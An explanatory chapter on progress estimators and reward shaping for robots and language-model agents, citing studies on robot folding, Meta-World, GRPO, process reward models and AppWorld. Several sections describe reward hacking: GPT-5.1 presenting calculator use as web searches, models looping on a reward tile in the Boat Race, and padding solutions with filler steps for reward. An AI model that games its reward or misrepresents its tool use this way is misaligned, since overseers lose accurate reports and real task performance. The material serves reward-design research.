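A robot folding a shirt has no remaining distance to measure. The cloth can lie in countless ways, and smoothing it out before the next fold can look like a step back. A designer who wants to reward progress therefore needs an *estimator*, a program or trained model that turns camera images or sensor readings into a number for how far the task has advanced, which can then serve as the potential Φ. But an estimate is sometimes wrong in ways that a distance on a map is not, and training reinforces any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour that exploits those errors.

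### Estimating how far a task has advanced

One approach is to predict how many steps remain. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained a vision-language model on recordings of people operating robots. For each moment, the model learned to predict the operator's next action and the number of time steps left until the goal. When the robot later practised alone, its reward for each action was the predicted number of steps before the action minus the predicted number after it. An action that lowered the prediction from 40 to 37 received a reward of 3. In a simulated task where one arm pushes a peg into a socket held by the other, the prediction rose when the robot dropped the peg. It also rose when the socket began to slip, although the slip was barely visible in one camera and invisible in the others.

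*ALOE* (2026) obtains a similar number differently. Its laundry-folding robot receives a reward of −1 on every step until the garment is neatly folded, so a learned estimate of its undiscounted return indicates how many steps remain. The robot receives a separate penalty for certain failures, such as shaking the clothes repeatedly.

Labels can also come from the order of frames in a video, since later frames in a recording of a success usually show more progress. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people mark where one subtask ends and the next begins, then gave each subtask an equal share of the scale from 0 to 1, so that a slow subtask counts no more than a quick one. Within a subtask, though, the label still rises with time, even when the person in the recording pauses and nothing changes. In *RoboStep*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) add that such labels teach a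 model little about stalling, losing progress or recovering, because they come from successful recordings.

A designer can also show a pretrained vision-language model the scene and ask how complete the task is. This needs no new labels, but it is hard to say what "63% folded" means. It is easier to judge which of two scenes is further along, and Müller and Kudenko used such comparisons for their simulated robot arm. When a simulator provides exact positions, a language model can instead write code that computes progress from them.

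Progress estimates have uses besides rewards. *SARM* (2025) uses one to weight each part of a set of T-shirt-folding demonstrations in training. A comparison policy trained only on the quicker demonstrations still failed when the shirt started out crumpled. In *Learning to Fold*, Larchenko (2026) trained one network to predict actions, success and progress, and used the predictions to detect failures and choose between possible actions. The system came first of 62 teams in the simulated round of a garment-folding competition and second in the final with real robots. Larchenko ran few controlled comparisons, so the result doesn't show how much the progress estimates contributed.

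### Why it matters how the estimate is paid

Suppose true progress runs from 0 to 1 and the estimate is never wrong by more than ε. If the reward is the change in the estimate, then without discounting an episode's total reward is the last estimate minus the first. The errors in between cancel, so the total is wrong by at most 2ε, however long the episode lasts. If the reward at each step is instead the estimate itself, the errors can add up, and after T steps the total can be wrong by as much as Tε.

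With ε = 0.1 and 300 steps, the error in total reward is at most 0.2 if the robot is rewarded for the change in measured progress, and at most 30 if it is rewarded for the level at each step. For example, a robot might stand for all 300 steps in front of a half-folded shirt that the learned measure scores as 60% folded. Rewarding the level gives it a total of 180 instead of 150, while rewarding the change adds the extra 0.1 only once.

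With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the error under level rewards can still reach ε / (1 − γ), which is 10 here. Potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero does even better, because it leaves only the error in the first estimate, which the agent can't influence.

The bound also requires the reward to subtract any fall in the estimate. If the estimate alternates between 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low, and the reward counts only the rises, a motionless robot receives 0.2 on every second step. Over 300 steps that adds up to 30, as bad as the worst case for level rewards.

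Rewarding differences can slow learning because the individual rewards are mostly noise, even though their total is reliable. A robot that finishes in 300 steps gains about 0.003 per step on average, while the error in a single reward can be as large as 0.2. The bound is also useful only when ε is small. If a shirt that is 40% folded looks 95% folded, ε is at least 0.55 and the bound is at least 1.1, which is more than the whole value of the task.

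### Progress functions written by a language model

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write the estimator. They described the robot, the objects and the task to it in Python code. In a single reply, it produced a list of subtasks, a function that identifies the current subtask from the state, and a progress function. For picking up and placing an object, the subtasks were "move to object", "grasp object", "move to goal" and "release object". Progress within a subtask is meant to run from 0 to 1, and the total adds 1 for each completed subtask, so a robot halfway through the third subtask should score 2.5.

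Training needs no further calls to the language model. At each step, the software finds the current subtask and turns its short description into a list of numbers, which it gives to the policy along with the usual observations. The reward is a potential-based shaping term, with the progress function as Φ, plus a bonus for meeting the success condition. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on this reward.

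They tested the system on ten tasks in Meta-World and five in ManiSkill, both simulators of robot arms, with five runs per task. They compared it with three baselines. ELLM rewarded completed subtasks, Text2Reward used a language model to write one dense reward for the whole task, and the third used the expert-written rewards that come with the simulators. The new system did best on nearly every task. In two of the hardest, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, it succeeded almost every time, while the baselines stayed below 15%.

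Replacing the progress reward with the experts' reward, while keeping the subtask descriptions, made the results much worse. Using Φ, the estimated progress itself, as the reward on every step also made them much worse. The success rate rose at first and then fell, even as the reward per episode kept rising.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues claim that their reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The formula has the right form, but their proof doesn't deal with the potential at the end of an episode. This hardly matters for a full episode of 500 steps at γ = 0.99, where the leftover term is less than 1% of the last potential, but it would be about 60% if the episode stopped after 50 steps. With PPO, they set γ to 0.8, so a success bonus 20 steps away counts for about 1% of its value. The theorem then preserves the best policy for an objective that gives distant success almost no weight, and the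 agent depends on the shaping reward to reach it.

The paper prints the code that GPT-4o wrote for picking and placing, and the progress function has several mistakes:

- While the hand approaches the object, progress stays at 0, because the code divides the current distance by itself instead of by the starting distance.
- During grasping, progress depends on how high the hand is, so lowering the hand to the object reduces it.
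- Once the object is in the air, the code divides the distance still to go by the distance the object has moved so far. For an object 1 cm from its start and 20 cm from the goal, total progress is 2 + (1 − 20) = −17.
- On completion, the function returns 1, although a value a moment earlier might have been well over 2.

This function is a sample of the model's output, and the trained agents may have used better ones. If its value were given as the reward at each step, it would discourage the robot from lifting the object at all. If it were used as a potential set to zero at the end of the episode, the best policy would stay the same but would be very hard to learn.

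### Milestones judged by a pretrained model

In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a pretrained model to estimate progress during training. They tested the method on language-model agents in simulations of household chores such as cleaning a cup (ALFWorld) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld).

For each task, a model first reads the instructions and one successful attempt, then writes four to ten intermediate milestones. Each milestone describes a situation rather than an action and has a fixed value between 0 and 1. In one example, seeing the cup is worth 0.10, holding it 0.25 and reaching the sink with it 0.40. The milestones don't change after that. As the agent works, the same model, with no training for the task, reads the agent's recent history and picks the most advanced milestone reached, whose value is used as Φ.

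Zhao and colleagues checked seven models against progress measures from the simulators. The models correctly identified which of two situations was further along 92.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They picked the right milestone less often, 74.7% of the time on average, compared with 15% to 20% for guessing. Qwen3-VL-32B, the model the researchers used in training, picked the right milestone in 86.7% of cases in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld.

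The baseline was GRPO, a training method that runs several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With an outcome reward, every action in an attempt gets the same credit. Zhao and colleagues instead gave each action its own credit, computed from the outcome and the later changes in Φ. The table shows success rates on held-out tasks, averaged over three runs.

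| Trained model | ALFWorld, outcome only | ALFWorld, with progress | ScienceWorld, outcome only | ScienceWorld, with progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 60.5% | 51.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7% | 72.1% | 66.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4% | 53.6% | 43.0% | 46.1% |

Progress rewards helped in all six cases, by about 5 percentage points on average. Part of the gain may come from judging actions separately, which the baseline didn't do. The method also had a successful example of every training task.

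Zhao and colleagues state that their objective is not policy-invariant. The shaping formula uses γ = 0.99, but they discount later rewards by 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94 per step. The intermediate potentials therefore no longer cancel, and the agent gains by making progress early and keeping it. They also keep the final potential. With their numbers, there is little risk that partial progress is worth more than success. Success earns 10 and an episode has at most 30 actions, so even a success on the last action is worth about 1.7 when discounted to the start, while all the potentials in a failed attempt add up to less than 1.

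### Training on real robots

Tan and colleagues trained their progress estimator on 3,400 hours of video of robots and people, then adapted it to each new task with one demonstration. It compares the current images with those from the previous step, the start and the goal, then averages the three estimates. On eight real tasks, including inserting parts and folding, robots trained with the estimator succeeded in 95.2% of attempts, compared with 68.0% for robots trained with an outcome reward. The two groups used different learning algorithms, so the reward may not be the only cause of the difference. In simulation, the success rates were much closer, at 81.0% with the estimator and 79.9% with the outcome reward.

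A more informative comparison, on three of the real tasks, replaced γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with a reward that lacked this form. The success rate fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the robots stalled in states that were "good enough". Tan and colleagues explain this with a proof that plain differences, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), reward an agent for staying at a high level of progress. But under plain differences an agent earns nothing by standing still, and it earns more by finishing than by waiting.

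The argument does hold when finishing is risky. Suppose a peg is nearly in place, with Φ = 0.9, and a final push either succeeds or ruins the attempt for good. Without discounting, the push gains 0.1 or loses 0.9, so it is worth trying only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. An extra reward of 1 for success lowers the threshold to 45%. With potential-based shaping and a final potential of zero, any chance of success makes the push worthwhile.

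Their claim of invariance has two gaps. The proof assumes an endless episode, and the reward formula has no rule for setting the final potential to zero. More seriously, the success reward comes from the same estimator, which counts a task as complete once Φ reaches 0.95. The theorem therefore preserves the best policy for producing a high estimate, whether or not the part is in place.

Ghasemipour and colleagues reward the plain difference in the predicted number of steps remaining, but discount future rewards at γ = 0.9. They calculate that this adds a penalty on every step equal to a tenth of the predicted number of steps remaining. They consider the penalty useful because it keeps the robot in situations that the human operators handled well. On real robots pushing blocks across a table, about 20 hours of practice raised the success rate from about 63% to 87% or 88%. The robots then learned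 to push a banana, which none of the recordings contained, and improved from 63% to 85% in about eight hours.

In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) need only one successful demonstration of each task. Their model, trained on ordinary videos, compares the robot's last few frames with short clips from the demonstration. It uses the best match's position in the demonstration as the robot's current progress, ignoring matches that are too weak. The robot earns 1 whenever its progress exceeds its previous best and 0 otherwise. They used this reward to improve a pretrained policy on a two-armed robot. The table gives successes in 30 test attempts, before training and after 90 practice attempts with each reward. RoboMeter is an estimator built on a vision-language model.

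| Task | Before training | Outcome reward | RoboMeter | New best, confident matches only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over an object | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

Clean folds were so rare that the outcome reward gave the robot almost nothing to learn from. In the handover, RoboMeter's estimates were harmful overall. Yang and colleagues' reward isn't potential-based either. It counts advances regardless of their size, so a robot that moves through the demonstration in 50 small advances receives twice as much reward as one that makes 25 larger ones.

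### When the estimate is wrong

Yang and colleagues also compared a successful fold with a failed one, awarding 1 point each time any estimator's output reached a new best. With four estimators other than their own, the failed fold earned between 82% and 97% as much as the successful one. Among these four, those based on vision-language models also gave much of the reward early in the successful attempt. With Yang and colleagues' own model, the failed fold earned 50% as much, but when they also accepted weak matches, it earned 1.89 times as much as the successful one. This comparison uses only one pair of recordings, but it fits the training results.

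Scenes that merely look finished cause similar errors. Tan and colleagues showed several models 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk. A third of the attempts were only partly successful, and large general models often classified near misses as successes. GPT-5 classified 83.9% of the attempts correctly. Tan and colleagues' estimator reached 92.8% with several cameras and 83.9% with one, since a hand can hide the object from a single camera. Some conditions don't show up in any image. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' peg task, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the researchers added a small reward based on the simulator's success check.

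Ghasemipour and colleagues found that even with a good estimator, success rates could fall if training continued past its peak, and they suggest better rules for when to stop. Adapting the estimator to the task with a single demonstration helps. Without that demonstration, Tan and colleagues' success rate fell from 85.0% to 63.2%, partly because the estimator sometimes rewarded bad actions in unfamiliar situations.

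Zhang, Yi and colleagues use a vision-language model to judge whether the current step is complete, rather than to score overall progress. Another model has already divided the task into steps and written a dense reward for each. Only the current step's reward is active, and when the step is judged complete, the policy receives a one-time bonus and moves to the next step's reward. On 75 simulated tasks, policies trained this way averaged 49.0%, compared with 4.4% to 11.8% for those trained with five estimators of overall progress and 8.8% for those trained with an outcome reward alone. The stepwise method has an advantage in this comparison because its reward code reads exact positions from the simulator, while the other estimators use only images. On cloth and other deformable objects, the outcome reward scored slightly higher than the stepwise one, 35.2% to 31.5%.

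This method depends heavily on avoiding a false "yes". When Zhang, Yi and colleagues deliberately added errors, wrongly accepting 30% of unfinished steps cut the success rate from 94.0% to 21.8%. Wrongly rejecting 30% of finished steps cut it only to 66.0%, because the robot could be checked again later. Checking more often also lowered the success rate in Meta-World, from 31.4% with a check every 128 steps to 12.7% with one every 16. If each check had a 2% chance of a false "yes", the chance of at least one would be about 8% over four checks and about 47% over 31.

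They also tested what happens when progress is lost and the system doesn't detect it. They disturbed trained robots partway through simulated tasks, for example by undoing a completed step. The robots recovered in 1.5% of cases when the record of the current step could only move forward, and in 76.0% when the vision-language model could move it back. The second rate was almost the same as with perfect information about the current step.

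## Activity rewards in language-model agents

Activity is harder to tell apart from progress in a language-model agent than in a robot, because the agent does its work by writing, searching and editing. A designer can count searches made and files changed, which roughly correspond to distance travelled, or tool calls per minute, which roughly correspond to speed. Tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time, are a measure of effort, since each one takes computing time. Like path length, the totals for searches, file changes and tokens can only go up, even when the agent undoes its work.

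### Why designers reward activity

Designers usually reward activity in language models for the same reason they reward a robot for moving. If a model never calls the search tool during training, an outcome reward can't teach it that searching helps. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list rewards for correct tool-call syntax, valid code and answers of a suitable length in their survey of training methods, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to correct itself, but very long answers accumulate errors and waste computation. Yang, Jiang and colleagues also warn that each added reward gives the model something new to exploit.

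Suppose an agent has 50 turns and earns a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0.1 for every well-formed tool call. It earns 1.8 if it finishes after eight calls, but 5 if it sends the same search query 50 times and never finishes. The policy with the highest reward is to spend 42 turns on needless calls and then complete the task in the last eight, for a total of 6.

The repeated search is a positive reward cycle because it earns reward and leaves the task where it was. Discounting doesn't limit that reward, since nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, according to Yang, Jiang and colleagues. As in the four-square chain with a time limit, a larger reward for success doesn't help. Rewarding only the first well-formed call would limit the total reward for such calls to 0.1 and still reward the model for learning the syntax.

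| Activity | What the designer wants | What earns as much without progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens written | Fuller reasoning | Repeating a paragraph |
| Reasoning steps | Careful working | Restating a step, or splitting it in two |
| Tool calls | Skill with the tool | Sending the same call again |
| Searches made | Answers based on evidence | Looking up something already found |
| Files changed | Work on the code | Making an edit and reversing it |

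Other designers reduce the reward for extra activity. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes training in which a model can try again after a wrong answer. A correct answer on turn t earns γᵗ, with γ below 1, and the model loses reward for repeating its earlier answers. With γ = 0.9, for example, a correct answer earns 0.90 on turn 1 and 0.66 on turn 4. Wrong guesses earn nothing, so another turn is useful only if it might produce the right answer.

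### Calculator hacking

Counting tool calls also leaves out what each call was for. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1, available in ChatGPT from November 2025, had a habit of using its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it among deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

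Neither publication traces the habit to a particular reward. One would expect it if training rewarded the model for using a web tool without checking whether the call found anything. A sum would then earn the same reward as a real search more easily, because the call is quick and almost never fails, while a search takes reading and may find nothing useful.

OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of undesired behaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive models. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that it continued in later models, with 11.0 cases per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.2 and 35.2 in GPT-5.4, although by then several other misbehaviours, such as fabricating facts, were far more common.

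Williams and colleagues had tried to predict the GPT-5.4 figure by giving the new model old conversations and having it write the next reply. Their forecast of 1.7 was about 21 times too low, their largest error for that model. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the test and real environments. The same method would still have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, because their automated audit covers what the model did in each conversation.

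### Language models in the Boat Race

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had language models play the Boat Race, where driving laps and stepping on and off one arrow tile earn the same visible reward. The model received the grid as text, the symbol for its boat and the available moves, but no description of the aim or the rewards. It could see its last four steps. Over a 50-move episode, perfect laps earn a visible reward of 25 and a hidden score of 50, while perfectly timed stepping on and off the tile earns the same visible reward and a hidden score of about 0.

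The table gives averages over 100 episodes, with no training on the task.

| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.98 | −14.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove almost perfect laps. In an episode that Çağatan and Zhao show in detail, GPT-5-mini began moving back and forth between two cells after step 36. It wrote in its reasoning that it had been oscillating, but continued until the episode ended.

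Çağatan and Zhao interpret this as reward hacking, but the average rewards don't fit that interpretation very well. A boat that shuttled perfectly would have earned 25, while GPT-5-mini earned 9.43, much less than the model that drove laps. They also call the behaviour of Qwen3-235B-Instruct a clear exploit, but its visible reward of −19.94 means that it entered only about ten arrow tiles in 50 moves, compared with 25 for perfect shuttling. This looks more like aimless movement. Telling the model to complete laps raised both scores.

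The training experiments give a clearer case. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. They used GRPO, the method that reinforces attempts scoring above their group's average. All four models started near the bottom of the scale, and all four learned to step on and off a single arrow tile. For the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the visible reward levelled off at about 22 and the hidden score ended near 0. (The run with 14 billion parameters stopped before it had fully converged.)

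Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration, arguing that the models find the loop immediately and training reinforces it, so they never try a full lap. This may explain why the models learned the loop instead of laps, but more exploration wouldn't necessarily have fixed the problem. If a group of attempts contained one perfect lap run and one perfect loop run, GRPO would reinforce both equally, so training would not favor laps even after a model discovered them.

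The lapping model earned slightly more than the trained ones, 24.07 against about 22. Both behaviours can earn 25, so the gap reflects how well each model carried out its behaviour. The loop may be safer for a model that sometimes misreads the grid, because it needs only two alternating moves, while a lap needs a different direction on each side of the ring.

None of the attempted fixes changed the reward. On the Boat Race, larger models still learned the loop, and so did models trained with an entropy bonus, which encourages more varied choices of tokens. A bonus ten times as strong made the output incoherent. On other grids, it didn't help to assign credit to individual steps, prompt the model to explore or show it ten past steps instead of two. A penalty for backing off an arrow tile would address the cause directly.

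Another of their grids, Island Navigation, is a better example of failed exploration. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. It loses a point per step, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or enters the water. The smaller models learned to head for the water, because they lost fewer points by drowning early than by wandering. Here the visible reward favours the intended behaviour, so a model that found the goal would have been rewarded for returning to it. In one run, the 14-billion-parameter model did find the goal and earned close to the maximum.

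### Rewarding every reasoning step

Rewarding individual reasoning steps gives a language model another way to collect reward without progress. A *process reward model* is trained to estimate whether each step of a solution is correct. Designers use it to give feedback before the final answer, as they use dense rewards for robots. But if they add up the step scores, the language model can collect more reward just by writing more steps.

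Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, showed that small models trained on maths problems can collect reward for steps that contain no mathematics. A correct final answer was worth 5 points, and each step also received a score between 0 and 1. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, one trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula". The first five scored between 0.93 and 0.98, for a total of 4.78, almost as much as a correct answer. The model then wrote single words and an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but each still added to the total, which reached 146.42.

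The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The result for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because performance worsened after that. Clip and Delta are two remedies that Gao and colleagues proposed.

| Reward | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
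| Correct answer + summed step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answer + Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answer + Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answer + Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The simplest way to remove the gain from padding is to reward the change in score. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the scores of successive steps. If each step earns its own score minus the previous one, a four-step solution earns

s₁ + (s₂ − s₁) + (s₃ − s₂) + (s₄ − s₃) = s₄

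The scores in between cancel. Ten filler steps before the last one add nothing, whatever they score.

Delta subtracts in the other direction. Each step earns its own score minus the *next* one, except that the second-to-last step keeps its whole score and the last earns nothing beyond the reward for a correct answer. The total for four steps is

(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + s₃ = s₁

This total doesn't depend on the number of steps either. The reversal changes how training assigns credit. From any step before the last, the remaining step rewards add up to that step's own score, so a step gets no credit for the padding that follows it.

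The model still has a small incentive to delay its answer, because writing another step can earn up to 1 point of credit that answering doesn't. Clip can remove this incentive by subtracting a threshold from each score and setting any positive result to zero, so good steps earn nothing and doubtful ones lose reward. This may be why the combination did best.

These remedies mainly prevented harm. The combination beat the reward for correct answers alone on five of six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, but by less than one percentage point each time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists Clip and Delta as remedies for repetition and excessive length.

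In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that when step scores were summed and wrong steps could score negatively, a model learned to write introductory thinking, which scored well, and to avoid the solution, where it might make mistakes. Training collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five maths benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

Cheng and colleagues instead made the value of a solution depend on its lowest-scoring step, so good steps added elsewhere couldn't make up for a weak one. The same model then reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% when they rewarded only correct answers, and it needed about a third as many training steps.

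The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another formula, which rewards each step with the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct. This logarithm is never above zero, so an extra step can't raise the total reward.

The next table compares these rules on a solution whose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The padded version adds ten filler steps, each scoring 0.95, before the last step. The threshold for Clip is 0.9.

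| Reward for the steps | Four steps | With ten filler steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of scores | 3.5 | 13.0 |
| Average score | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Change from the previous score | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Clip | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Lowest score | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sum of logarithms | −0.54 | −1.05 |

Averaging the reward over steps doesn't remove the gain from padding, because easy filler steps raise the average. Gao and colleagues tested artificially padded solutions and found that, with either averaging or a fixed penalty per step, some kinds of repetition could still earn more reward than the correct solution.

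Rules that give no reward for extra steps can still reward a model for leaving steps out. When the reward is a sum of logarithms, an empty answer scores zero, the highest possible value. Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they trained a model using only step scores. The model eventually began to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Their process reward model scored each step without information about what would follow, so it gave these harmless openings high scores.

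Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. But in another run, with the step rewards doubled, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

Even when padding earns no extra reward, a correctness score doesn't measure progress. A step that accurately restates the question can score as high as one that solves half the problem, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a process reward model may reward steps that only look plausible. The change in score rewards progress only if the score rises as the solution nears completion, as an estimate of the chance of eventual success is meant to do.

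## Progress read from the state of an agent's work

A score for reasoning steps depends on what the model writes, but when an agent edits files or changes a database, the designer can look at the work itself. The state of the files, database or application is the closest thing such an agent has to a physical position. To measure progress, the designer also needs to know how close that state is to the finished job. Many training tasks already include automatic checks that test at the end whether the agent succeeded, and the designer can run the same checks after every turn.

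### Groups in which every attempt fails

Designers want such a measure largely because of how they train these agents. Many use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the method that compares several attempts at the same task. It gives each attempt i an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group + ε)

Rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training reinforces attempts with a positive advantage and discourages those with a negative one. If one of eight attempts succeeds and receives a reward of 1, its advantage is about 2.5 and each failure's is about −0.35. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

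With a success rate of p and G attempts per group, the share of groups without a success is (1 − p)ᴳ. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate that with eight attempts per group, 66% of groups are wasted in this way at a success rate of 5%, and 92% at 1%. With 16 attempts, 44% of groups are still wasted at the 5% rate.

Long tasks make this worse. Suppose a task takes ten correct steps in a row and the agent gets each one right half the time. It succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, so with groups of eight, about one group in 128 contains a success.

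Some training systems discard these groups and sample new ones, which uses extra computing time and removes the tasks the agent most needs to learn. Another option is to reward activity. *SpeechGym* (2026), which trains voice agents, adds 0.1 for every tool call that runs successfully and subtracts 0.1 for every one that fails. Four failed attempts might then score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10 instead of four zeros. But an agent can earn this reward by repeating a useless call.

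In *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a safer fallback, which applies only when every attempt in a group fails. They then rank the attempts by coverage, the share of steps that led to an observation the agent hadn't yet seen in that attempt, so returning to earlier observations earns no credit. They acknowledge that coverage doesn't measure how close an attempt came to success. When they resumed failed attempts from where each had stopped, those with higher coverage did only slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant.

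Acceptance checks are more informative about the task. For *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a Linux terminal. At the end of each attempt, they rewarded it with the number of checks passed, divided by 20. After training, the model solved 64.0% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, up from 49.4%. An earlier run with a 0-or-1 reward reached 47.2%, but it started from a weaker model and used different tasks. Yang, Shi and colleagues say their results don't isolate the effect of the denser reward.

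### Rerunning the checks after every turn

A count at the end shows how far an attempt got, but not which turns got it there. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rerun the acceptance checks after each turn. Their measure of progress, Φ, is the fraction of checks passed. They count only checks that fail at the start, so Φ begins at 0. The reward for turn t is

rₜ = c × (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), with c = 0.5

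The agent gains reward when a turn makes a new check pass, loses reward when a turn breaks one, and gets nothing when a turn only reads something.

Ma and colleagues use these rewards to compare both whole attempts and individual turns. For whole attempts, they add c times the final progress to the outcome reward and apply the GRPO formula to the sum. For turns, they take each turn's return, which is the outcome reward plus all progress rewards from that turn onwards, and subtract the average return over every turn of every attempt at the task. They add the attempt-level and turn-level results to get each turn's advantage.

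They illustrate this with a request to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and switch off the other two alarms, Gym and Work. There are three checks, one for each change. In attempt A, the agent only reads the list of alarms and then says the job is done. In attempt B, it moves the wake-up alarm and switches off Gym but leaves Work on. In attempt C, it makes all three changes.

| Attempt | Turn | Φ after the turn | Reward | Return from here on | Total advantage |
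| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Read the alarms | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.443 |
| A | Declare completion | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.443 |
| B | Read the alarms | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | −0.686 |
| B | Set alarm to 06:00 | 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.333 | −0.686 |
| B | Switch off Gym | 2/3 | 0.167 | 0.167 | −0.853 |
| B | Declare completion | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | −1.019 |
| C | Read the alarms | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.962 |
| C | Set alarm to 06:00 | 1/3 | 0.167 | 1.5 | 1.962 |
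| C | Switch off Gym | 2/3 | 0.167 | 1.333 | 1.795 |
| C | Switch off Work | 1 | 0.167 | 1.167 | 1.629 |
| C | Declare completion | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.462 |

A and B both fail, but B now ranks above A. Within B, setting the alarm gets 0.167 more credit than the next turn, which equals the reward for setting it. Declaring completion with an alarm still on gets the least credit. If the agent switched Gym off, on and off again, the rewards would be 0.167, −0.167 and 0.167, so it would gain nothing from the extra turns.

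Without C, an outcome reward would give both A and B an advantage of zero. With progress added, comparing whole attempts gives A an advantage of −0.71 and B an advantage of 0.71.

### What helped on AppWorld

Ma and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which unit tests check whether the agent has completed a request. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on 90 tasks, with three runs per method. The table shows the percentage of the 168 test tasks completed. The third row shows the best result from four outcome-only methods for each model size.

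| Training | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.8 | 19.5 | 37.3 |
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Best outcome-only method | 67.5 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| GRPO with final progress added | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| ProCredit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| ProCredit with γ = 0.95 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |

ProCredit scored highest at every model size, but its lead was sizeable only with the smallest model. The 0.2-point lead at 35 billion parameters is well within the variation between runs. On a second test set of 417 tasks, some of them in apps the agent had never used, ProCredit led the best outcome-only method by 3.9, 0.7 and 1.4 points. It also beat GRPO by 2 to 4 points in ToolSandbox, another environment, but that gap amounts to less than one of the 21 test tasks.

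Ma and colleagues attribute the shrinking lead to larger models failing less often, which leaves less for progress to add. Even the smaller models didn't always benefit. Among groups in which every attempt failed, only 54.9% at 4 billion parameters and 38.6% at 9 billion contained attempts that differed in progress.

Adding final progress to each attempt's score didn't reliably beat plain GRPO. ProCredit scores attempts the same way but also compares turns. That comparison counts the outcome reward a second time, so the timing of progress might not be the only reason for the improvement. Another variant helps separate the two effects. It kept the second count of the outcome but spread each turn's progress reward over the words the model wrote in that turn. At 4 billion parameters it completed only 63.2% of tasks, which suggests that crediting progress to whole turns matters for small models.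 At 35 billion it did as well as ProCredit.

This doesn't contradict the results of Yang, Shi and colleagues, who also reward only the final count. They train a second network, called a critic, to predict the final score from an unfinished attempt. A turn that raises the prediction gets credit, so the critic identifies which turns made progress.

### The cost of discounting

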